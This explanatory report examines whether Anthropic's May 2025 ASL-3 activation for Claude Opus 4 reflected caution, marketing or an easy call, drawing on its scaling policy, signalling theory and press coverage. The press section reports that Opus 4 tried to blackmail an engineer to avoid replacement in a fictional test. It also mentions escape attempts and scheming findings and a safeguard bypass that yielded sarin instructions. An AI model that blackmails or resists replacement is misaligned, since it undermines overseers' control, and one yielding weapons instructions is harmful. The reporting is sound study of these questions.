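# Caution, marketing or an easy call: how Anthropic's May 2025 activation of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 was received

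## What did Anthropic decide in May 2025, and what are the three readings?

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and it put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had never before applied to a new model. It did so because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help to a person with only basic scientific training in making a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic did not say that the model could do this. Some observers saw the activation of ASL-3 as honest caution, some as advertising for a powerful product, and some as an easy choice by a company that already had the safeguards ready.

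### A promise with a condition

The activation grew out of an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, describes this as a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even further development, until they are. Its main example, which is close to Anthropic's case, is a model that could coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get that coaching, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. These commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about how near the danger is can accept the same one, since those who think the danger remote expect it to require little beyond some testing.

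The hard part is knowing when the "if" condition has been met. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers test easier things instead, such as whether the model can answer difficult biology questions. A poor score is decent evidence that the model is far from being able to help someone make a weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Developers can allow for this by leaving a buffer, as Anthropic's rule does, so that safeguards apply once tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, rather than only once it is clearly present.

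### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy that Anthropic first published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1, the lowest level, covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but whose knowledge was too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine would find. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at this level. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a low level of autonomy.

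In its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two, and they did after twenty months.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separated how dangerous a model is from what protects it, which the first version of the policy had combined. A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. An AI Safety Level, which used to refer to a class of models, now refers to the safeguards. Opus 4 is therefore a model released under ASL-3 safeguards rather than, strictly speaking, "an ASL-3 model", and this distinction affects what Anthropic was admitting about it.

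The threshold at issue concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force on the day of the release, a model reaches this threshold, labelled CBRN-3, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. An appendix compares would-be attackers who have full access to the model with the same people using the online resources of 2023. In both cases they have funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic fixed the baseline at 2023 to measure how much risk the current generation of models adds to the world as it stood then.

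The threshold is imprecise. The body of the policy refers to help that lets people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix refers to help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Taken literally, the appendix's wording sets a lower bar, since help with a single stage would be enough. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a list of specific abilities that would lead it to act. It treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. The public therefore cannot determine from Opus 4's test results whether the model crosses the threshold.

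### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decided the outcome in May 2025. To keep a new and notably stronger model at ASL-2, Anthropic's staff must show that it is sufficiently far below the threshold. If they can't, Anthropic strengthens the safeguards without waiting for evidence that the model is dangerous. Staff have to map the likely ways attackers could use the model and run tests that give strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills. They also have to show that skilled people, working on versions without the usual safety training, still cannot draw those skills out, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing.

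Under this rule-out standard, if the staff cannot make that case, the company must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then has to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model does not need the level above. Anthropic noted in the policy that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

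Saying that a model "triggered" ASL-3 can mean either that tests showed it to be dangerous or that tests no longer showed it to be safe. In May 2025 Anthropic asserted only the second.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the two models, says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", and was releasing it under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". The public announcement called the move a "precautionary and provisional action", and the newsletter Obsolete quoted that phrase the same day in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

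The step was precautionary because it was not based on a finding of danger, and provisional because testing would continue. Anthropic wrote that if the model turned out to be below the threshold, "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". The company did rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the level it expected to require for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant abilities to need ASL-3, so that model stayed at ASL-2.

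Several results had raised concerns about Opus 4. It did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous model, on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some of the outside experts Anthropic had asked to probe it for dangerous behaviour reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Trials of how much the model helped novices with weapons planning added to the concerns. One internal team wrote up the evidence and a second team criticised the write-up. The decision then fell to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, who had taken over the post in October 2024.

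Kaplan also explained the decision to TIME's Perrigo, who quoted him in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan also talked about a user trying to synthesise something like COVID, and said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Both remarks are consistent with the rule-out standard, but a reader who remembers only the second will think Anthropic had announced that the model was dangerous.

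It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a choice. Under the RSP, a model that the company cannot clear must go to ASL-3, which makes the activation an act of compliance. But in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had decided weeks or months earlier, some time after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the rule might bind, and it expected the protections to need refinement and wanted to start early. The announcement also described the company as choosing to "err on the side of caution". These accounts are consistent if Anthropic chose the protections before it knew whether the rule would require them, and the test results then made them obligatory.

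### The safeguards

The first half of ASL-3 is meant to stop people from misusing the model through Anthropic's own products. It relies mainly on filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that read what the user types and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related content in real time. The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field despite its training to refuse. The reasoning is that a novice would need sustained help. In its report on these safeguards, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would have to ask the model dozens of questions over weeks if not months, so a trick that extracts one fact matters far less than one that works every time. The filters are therefore not designed to withhold a single fact such as the chemical formula for sarin. At first they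 covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations, cash rewards for outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and a routine for retraining the filters against each new attack. Vetted customers with legitimate scientific work can get exemptions. Anthropic expected the filters to add a "moderate" amount of computing to normal operations.

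The second half protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever steals them can run the model on other machines without the filters, which would make the first half pointless. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company devices run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, slower copying means a thief has to stay unnoticed for longer. Anthropic called this control preliminary. The standard as a whole covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

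### The order of events

Anthropic keeps a public history of the policy's versions. Together with the release documents, it gives this sequence:

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP. It places its current models at ASL-2 and describes the ASL-3 measures as in preparation.
- 15 October 2024: The company rewrites the policy around Capability Thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It also posts a non-binding outline of the ASL-3 filters and security controls that its teams are building.
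- February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. In Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* it sees a "substantial probability" that its next model may require ASL-3 safeguards, and reports significant progress towards having them ready.
- 31 March 2025: A revision adds the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, above the one for novices.
- 14 May 2025: A further revision widens the group of insiders against whom ASL-3 security need not protect.
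- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has ASL-3 protections, according to Anthropic's help page for users, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*.

### Three readings of the same decision

No outside authority required any of this. As Perrigo noted, Anthropic itself judges whether it is keeping to the RSP, it can change the policy, and it would face no penalty for a breach except perhaps damage to its reputation. The activation is therefore open to different interpretations.

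On the caution reading, Anthropic had genuine doubts about a real danger and kept its promise by applying stricter safeguards to its best product before anyone had proved them necessary. If this reading is right, the activation is evidence that an if-then commitment can lead a company to act even when no law requires it.

According to the marketing reading, Anthropic made the announcement partly for publicity, or at least welcomed the publicity. By warning that Opus 4 might help a novice build a bioweapon, the company also told customers and investors that the model was highly capable in biology and that Anthropic was more responsible than its rivals.

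On the easy-call reading, Anthropic gave up so little that its sincerity hardly matters. It had been building the safeguards since at least 2024, the filters affected only a small part of traffic, and it still released the model. On this reading, the decision doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep its promise if that meant giving up more.

These readings answer different questions. The marketing reading is about Anthropic's motive, and the easy-call reading is about how much it gave up. The caution reading assumes a sincere motive and also claims that a written promise changed what the company did. All three can be true together, because a company can believe its own warning, enjoy the attention and have the filters ready in time. Anthropic hoped for this kind of overlap. In 2023 it wrote of a "race to the top", in which competition between companies would push them to solve safety problems,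 and it has argued that the RSP gives it a commercial reason to finish safeguards early, since it would lose customers if it had to hold a model back. A commercial benefit therefore doesn't prove bad faith, and having the safeguards ready can be seen as good planning as easily as a lack of sacrifice. The readings conflict only in their strong forms. If people inside Anthropic were confident that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold and announced a doubt they did not have, the caution reading is false, however good the safeguards were.

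## What evidence could tell caution from advertising or an easy choice?

Outsiders can't know what Anthropic's staff privately believed about Opus 4, though knowing it would settle much of the argument. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) considers two AI developers who profess the same ethical commitments, one honestly and the other to please customers and regulators. Nobody can detect their intentions, but outsiders can work out how an insincere company would have behaved and look for places where a sincere one would have behaved differently. Economists have used this approach since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants.

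### When words are enough

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and don't commit the sender to anything. The usefulness of such talk depends on whether the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. In the limiting case, the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, and the listener can learn nothing from the message (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT). *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that all such talk can be dismissed and the view that communication generally leads to good outcomes.

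Every AI developer wants the public to believe it is careful, whether or not it is, so the statement "We are a careful company" is not by itself evidence of caution.

The warning "We can't rule out that our new model would help someone make a bioweapon" is harder to classify. Most firms would rather not have people believe this about their product. If the warning frightens customers and attracts regulators, a company has reason to give it only when it has real doubts, so the warning is informative even though it is easy to make. If it impresses customers and investors, a company might give it without real doubts. How informative Anthropic's warning was therefore depends partly on how each of its audiences took it.

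### Signals that cost something

The standard theory of costly signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which concerns employers who can't tell how good applicants are until after hiring them. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, but *y* units of it cost a weaker worker *y* and a stronger worker only *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

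A weaker worker skips education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. A stronger worker gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are stronger turns out to be true. The sorting works only because the signal is easier to acquire for people who have the quality in question.

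A signal can also fail, in ways that bear on Anthropic. Suppose half the workers are stronger and half weaker, and the employer, expecting both kinds to meet the education requirement, pays 1.5 to those who meet it and 1 to those who don't. If the requirement is below half a unit, everyone meets it and the employer can't tell the two kinds apart. If workers can get only one unit of education or three, one is too little to distinguish the stronger workers, and three cost them more than they gain. Spence also notes that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Safeguards that pay for themselves have the same problem, because a company could install them for profit alone, however good they are.

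Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Anthropic releases models several times a year and has a reputation to lose, which gives it another way to make its statements believable.

### What CSET said about Anthropic

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to make good on them, and it distinguishes four mechanisms. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are built in from the start. Installment costs come later, and reducible costs are incurred up front but can shrink over time, depending on what the signaller does.

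One of the report's case studies was about Anthropic, which had held back its first chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the report as saying that Anthropic had shown "its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. The report classed the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it could not expect to recoup. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison reportedly led to a confrontation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

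Activating ASL-3 was a different sort of act, since Opus 4 went on sale the day Anthropic announced the activation. It still involved all four mechanisms to some degree. The RSP tied Anthropic's hands. Building the filters and security controls was a sunk cost, though a reducible one if later models could reuse them. The computing to run the filters was an installment cost, but a weak one, because the protections were provisional.

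Sunk costs are weaker evidence of caution than they seem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that spending money in advance would do little to reassure them, because a state with aggressive plans has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one and would willingly spend as much. The stakes for a company are far smaller, but a firm that intends to cut corners later could also benefit from a reputation for care.

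### A small model with invented numbers

Suppose safeguards cost a company c, and looking careful gains it B through sales, recruitment, investment or goodwill in government. A sincere company also values avoiding the harm it expects, at v. An insincere company adopts the safeguards only if c is at most B, while a sincere one adopts them if c is at most B + v. Adopting them therefore distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only when c is above B and no higher than B + v.

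Take B = 10 and v = 5. These numbers are made up and describe no real company.

- At c = 3, both companies act, and an observer learns nothing about which is which.
- At c = 12, the insincere company would lose 2 by acting and does nothing. The sincere company gains 15 in its own terms for a price of 12, so it acts.
- At c = 20, neither company acts, and again the observer learns nothing.

The two companies here spend the same amount, whereas Spence's workers face different costs. The logic is the same because the money buys something that only the sincere company values.

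The marketing reading means that B was large, and the easy-call reading means that c was small. In the model, either would put c below B, where an insincere company would act too. Neither changes the decision of the sincere company, which acts at c = 3 because the safeguards are worth having. A low c therefore makes the activation weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it is not evidence of insincerity.

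Real observers know neither B nor c, so they have to deal in probabilities. Say an observer starts at 50% that Anthropic is sincere, and thinks a sincere company would have activated ASL-3 in these circumstances with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.70. These figures are invented as well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sincerity after the activation is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58.

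The observer should move from 50% to about 58%, a real but small change. Under the same assumptions, the observer would have dropped to about 14% if Anthropic had released Opus 4 under the old safeguards. Activating the stricter safeguards was like passing an easy test, which is much weaker evidence than failing one.

The model leaves out Anthropic's promise to follow its RSP. Suppose breaking the RSP would have lost the company another 4 in reputation. An insincere company would then act at any cost up to 14, and a sincere one at any cost up to 19. At c = 12, where only the sincere company acted before, both now do. The more strongly a promise binds, the less keeping it reveals about motive, because insincere companies keep it too. This makes it hard to use the activation as proof both that the promise was binding and that Anthropic was sincere. But the penalty applies only if outsiders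 would notice a breach, and that would have been difficult here because Anthropic judged its own compliance.

The model also assumes that both companies gain equally from looking careful, but Patell and Guest's argument suggests they may not. If a reputation for care is worth 16 to a company that plans to exploit it, that company will accept a higher cost than the sincere one, which stops at 15, so there is no cost that only the sincere company would accept. v also depends on how likely the company thinks the harm is. A sincere company that considers the danger remote has a small v and will behave almost exactly like one that doesn't care.

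### Where the readings come apart

The timing of the announcement is weak evidence. The RSP attaches safeguards to releases, so an announcement on the day Opus 4 came out would be expected under all three readings. The order of events inside the company would be more useful evidence of whether the test results, the state of the safeguards or the marketing calendar drove the decision.

Publicity is hard to interpret too, because a cautious company also has good reasons to publish its decision, particularly if it hopes its rivals will copy it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from a business newsletter, describes the company's actions as quite understandable but finds the way Anthropic justifies them unusual, which gives cynics something to cite. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's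 chief AI scientist, more harshly accuses the company of having used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her charge can be checked by testing the safeguards, since filters that withstand outsiders' attacks are much harder to fake than an announcement.

Rule changes matter because a company that writes its own rules can lower c, the burden of keeping a promise, by redefining what the promise requires. Rosenstock connects this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If customers and governments come to reward the label "ASL-3", Anthropic has a reason to keep the label while weakening the safeguards it stands for. But companies also revise rules because they have learned that the old ones were badly written, so the content of a change and the reasons given for it matter more than the fact that the rules changed.

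The best evidence should come from occasions when caution is expensive, which will probably become more common. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) noted that more capable models may bring in more revenue, so keeping a transparency promise would cost a company more if it delayed a release. In the model, this raises c from 3 towards 12, and the two kinds of company begin to act differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Toner saw a pause by OpenAI as a positive sign but cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before moving ahead.

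Anthropic's later record seems mixed at first sight. The company kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. But it also dropped a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if another developer had done so first, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Even a clear failure later would not prove that Anthropic was insincere in May 2025. The cost may have risen so far that even a sincere company would give way, as in the c = 20 case, or the company may have changed. Patell and Guest call the second possibility the "type shift" problem. In standard signalling models the sender's character is fixed, but in practice the people in charge leave or change their minds. Conduct in 2026 is therefore better evidence about how far to trust Anthropic now than about what its staff believed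 when they released Opus 4.

The predictions below take each reading on its own. Where two columns agree, the evidence in that row can't decide between them.

| Evidence | Caution | Marketing | Easy call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Anthropic acts when its tests stop ruling out the danger, even if that complicates a launch | The warning suits a launch or a funding round, whatever the tests found | Anthropic acts once the safeguards are ready |
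| Cost | Anthropic accepts costs greater than the commercial return | Costs stay below the expected gain in sales, investment or reputation | Costs are small, whatever the gain |
| Publicity | Anthropic publishes weaknesses and awkward results, and does unseen work as carefully as visible work | Announcements dwell on how capable the model is and promise more than the safeguards deliver | No firm prediction |
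| Rule changes | Rules hold or tighten as the danger nears, and Anthropic explains any loosening on safety grounds | Well-known promises survive while obscure requirements weaken | Anthropic loosens the requirements it can't meet cheaply or in time |
| Conduct when caution becomes expensive | Anthropic delays or withholds a model, up to some limit | Anthropic keeps the caution that earns credit and drops the rest | Anthropic releases the model anyway or rewrites the rule |

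## How did the press report the decision?

Journalists had three stories to cover. Opus 4 was a strong new coding product, Anthropic had put it under stricter safeguards because of a possible weapons risk, and the model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a separate safety test. Coding dominated the coverage on launch day, 22 May, and blackmail dominated it the next day. TIME and several smaller outlets led with the weapons risk, and some reporters confused it with the blackmail test.

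### TIME's exclusive

Perrigo wrote the fullest account, for TIME. Kaplan had spoken to the magazine earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards. TIME held the article under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, but published it by mistake before Anthropic's livestream, which was scheduled for 9:30 am Pacific time. VentureBeat's *Time Magazine appears to accidentally publish embargoed story* reported that programmers and bloggers on X had spotted the article before TIME took it down. According to Obsolete, it went back up at about 9:45 am Pacific time with a time stamp of 6:45 am. The three-hour gap suggests that someone confused time zones and first published the article at 9:45 am New York time instead of Pacific time.

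Taking the article down didn't stop the news from spreading, because someone had posted a full copy on the aggregator NewsBreak. Roush (2025), in *Time magazine publishes embargoed tech article*, quoted VentureBeat telling readers it had reproduced this copy "in the interest of transparency". In a later version of its story, VentureBeat says only that the NewsBreak copy had also been taken down.

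Because of the accident, the first confirmed news of Opus 4 was a warning about bioweapons. VentureBeat still covered it mainly as a product leak. It linked the article to rumours about a model codenamed "Neptune", noted that the new Claude was "smart enough" to potentially help novices create bioweapons, and said the article gave few details about the model's size, price or benchmark scores.

The time-zone mistake does not look like a publicity stunt. The interview is stronger evidence that Anthropic wanted attention for the warning, because the company made its chief scientist available to a national magazine before the launch. But Anthropic staff also briefed Fortune about the product in advance, and such briefings are routine.

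Perrigo called the launch the RSP's "first real test" and opened with Kaplan's view that the newest models might help terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic. Kaplan mentions synthesising something like COVID in the fourth paragraph and expresses his uncertainty in the sixth. There he said the specific worry was that a novice terrorist "like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, might make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 made this possible, he said, but it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

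He also said Anthropic focused on biology because most of the other dangerous things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. In trials graded by biosecurity experts, novices' performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models, though Perrigo did not report the figures.

Some of Kaplan's other comments fit the easy-call reading. He said Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse, and that some bioweapons could kill people without, in the company's view, causing a pandemic. Anthropic wanted to target only "the most pernicious" cases, partly because broader filters would make Claude less useful than its rivals. "We really don't want to impact customers," he said, adding that other companies might follow if Anthropic could restrain itself without taking an economic hit. That is a sensible way to spread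 a safety practice, though it depends on restraint costing the company little.

Perrigo pointed out that the RSP is voluntary and that no outside body enforces it, and reported that unnamed critics feared such policies would fail when they mattered most. Perrigo also credited Anthropic with having kept to the RSP so far. The article noted that Congress had passed no rules for the most advanced AI and that the RSP was one of the few existing constraints on any AI company.

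### Launch day was mostly about coding

Many readers on 22 May would have learned nothing about ASL-3. A short Reuters item by Dastin (2025), *Startup Anthropic says its new AI model can code for hours*, covered only the coding claim and the release of Sonnet 4. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model can work autonomously* led with the model's ability to work for nearly a full workday. CNBC's launch story, which NBC Miami ran as *Anthropic launches Claude 4, its most powerful AI model yet*, covered coding, writing and revenue but not the safeguards. *Anthropic touts improved Claude AI models*, on the site of the South African broadcaster eNCA, also omitted the safeguards, although it described Anthropic as more cautious than its competitors.

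Fortune gave the safeguards several paragraphs, but placed them below Anthropic's valuation and its lead over OpenAI and Google in coding. Goldman and Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet*, wrote that Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 could meet the ASL-2 threshold. This reverses the rule-out standard and makes the stricter safeguards look optional. They also wrote that Anthropic "did not say what triggered the decision", but the company's system card, published the same day, gave the reasons.

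*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (Axios, 2025) presented the safeguards as a sign of the model's strength. It said Anthropic had needed new controls for the model "because of its power" and quoted a post by Jan Leike, who leads safety work at the company: "The model is so strong that we had to turn on additional safety mitigations". Leike's post did not mention that Anthropic was unsure whether the model needed them. A customer could easily read the post as praise for Opus 4, as people who see such warnings as marketing would expect, though one post is weak evidence of a plan.

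Other stories put the weapons risk first and reported it more carefully. The Decoder named the risk in its headline, *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*. A second CNBC story, carried by NBC DFW, focused on ASL-3 and stated that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

That second story also reused a quotation from Kaplan in a way that made it look like part of the case for ASL-3. In CNBC's launch story, Kaplan was talking about handing long pieces of office work to an AI agent, and said that the more complex the task, the greater the risk that the model would "kind of go off the rails". The second story placed the remark just after its account of the weapons safeguards. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* then reworded the remark but kept the quotation marks, so that Kaplan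 appeared to warn that "the model may behave unpredictably".

### The blackmail test

A blackmail test unrelated to weapons dominated the coverage on 23 May. Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and designed the scenario so that its only real options were to accept replacement or try blackmail. It tried blackmail in 84% of runs even when told that its replacement had similar values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

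Semafor published *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) before 8 am Eastern time on 23 May. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) and Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) also led with the blackmail test. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* didn't mention ASL-3 or weapons.

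Some reporters kept the two subjects apart. Nolan put ASL-3 in its own section. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the Level 3 ranking was largely about nuclear and biological weapons, but it presented the ranking as a finding that the model posed "significantly higher risk" and left out Anthropic's doubt. Crouse's article for the trade site TechRepublic, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), led with the safeguards. Crouse was sceptical about the blackmail result because the researchers had written blackmail into the scenario as a last resort, and thought misuse by malicious people was a likelier threat than unprompted blackmail.

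Other reporters merged the blackmail findings with the ASL-3 decision. In *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, published in the English edition of the Spanish technology site Xataka, Pastor described the blackmail test, compared it with the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response". The Decoder's blackmail story began by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical after tests revealed blackmail and escape attempts, although its next paragraph correctly tied ASL-3 to weapons. *Anthropic's Claude AI gets smarter* (2025), from the French news agency AFP, mentioned "safeguards against rogue behavior" but not the weapons safeguards.

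Anthropic's documents do not support a link between the blackmail test and the stricter safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the measures governing use of the model "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". In the system card, Anthropic explained the decision in terms of the weapons threshold and put the blackmail test in a separate assessment of the model's behaviour. The filters could not have prevented the blackmail anyway, because they detect weapons-related content and an email threatening to expose an affair contains none.

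The system card may have encouraged the mistaken belief that Anthropic introduced ASL-3 to stop blackmail. Its abstract lists the tests required by the RSP together with the behaviour assessment, then says that Anthropic chose ASL-3 "informed by the testing described here". A reporter working quickly through 120 pages could reasonably have assumed that this testing included the blackmail test. The mistake affects how people judge the activation, because anyone who believes it will conclude that the safeguards were for show.

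### Whom the reporters quoted

Nearly everyone quoted about Opus 4 worked for Anthropic.

| Story | Main angle | People and groups quoted or cited on Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME, 22 May | Weapons risk | Kaplan, an Anthropic spokesperson, unnamed critics |
| Goldman and Nolan, Fortune, 22 May | Valuation and coding | Two named Anthropic employees, a spokesperson, a customer's remark supplied by Anthropic |
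| Axios, 22 May | Coding | Leike |
| NBC Miami, from CNBC | Coding and autonomy | Kaplan and Anthropic's product chief |
| NBC DFW, from CNBC | ASL-3 | Kaplan |
| RTTNews | ASL-3 | Kaplan, reworded |
| Axios, 23 May | Blackmail and deception | Leike, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Apollo Research |
| Nolan, Fortune, 23 May | Blackmail | An Anthropic spokesperson, Apollo Research |
| BBC | Blackmail | An Anthropic researcher |
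| AFP, 23 May | Launch and "rogue behavior" | Amodei, Anthropic's product chief, Apollo Research |
| The Decoder | Blackmail and other odd behaviour | An Anthropic researcher |
| Pastor, Xataka | Blackmail and weapons | Kaplan, from TIME |
| Crouse, TechRepublic, 27 May | ASL-3 | Nobody by name |

Apollo Research was the only outside group that appeared repeatedly in the coverage. It had tested an early version of Opus 4 for scheming and deception and advised against releasing that version. Its findings did not concern weapons, and reporters took them from Anthropic's system card. AFP included Apollo's comment that the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice, but Axios left the comment out.

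None of the stories in the table quotes an independent biosecurity specialist on whether the test results justified ASL-3, or an independent security researcher on whether the safeguards would work. The thirteen articles draw on the same few employees and documents, so they add almost no independent support for Anthropic's account of the danger.

Specialist newsletters were more critical. On launch day, Obsolete accused Anthropic of dropping earlier commitments. The following week, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) argued that the release showed how fragile voluntary governance was. It also reported that a researcher had bypassed the safeguards and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin. This was a troubling result for the model but a poor test of the new filters, which at first covered only biological weapons. The newsletter repeated Kaplan's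 COVID remark but left out his statement that Anthropic wasn't sure.

No story in the table suggested that Anthropic had issued the weapons warning to advertise Opus 4. AFP came closest, calling the company "no stranger to hyping up the prospects of AI", but it based this on Amodei's predictions about when AI would match human thinking. The lack of such suggestions is only weak evidence that the warning wasn't marketing, because the reporters consulted few outsiders and so were unlikely to hear anyone question the company's motives.

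*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune newsletter published on 27 May, took the opposite view and praised Anthropic for transparency. Goldman also described a social media backlash in which some people said the test results made users distrust both the model and the company. This suggests that publishing alarming findings harmed Anthropic's reputation, which fits the caution reading. The complaints were about the model's "ratting behavior", its tendency in some tests to report wrongdoing to the authorities, so they don't show how customers reacted to the bioweapons warning. Goldman worried that the backlash would teach other companies to disclose less, and criticised "fear-mongering headlines" about tests that used fictional scenarios. The newsletter quoted one independent researcher, Nathan Lambert of the AI research institute AI2, on why people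 who track AI need information about models, but not on ASL-3.

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives was much more prominent by April 2026. That month, Entrepreneur published an article about Claude Mythos, *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision.'* (Small, 2026), with a subheading that quoted critics calling the warning "a big marketing ploy".

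## Was there enough danger to justify the precaution?

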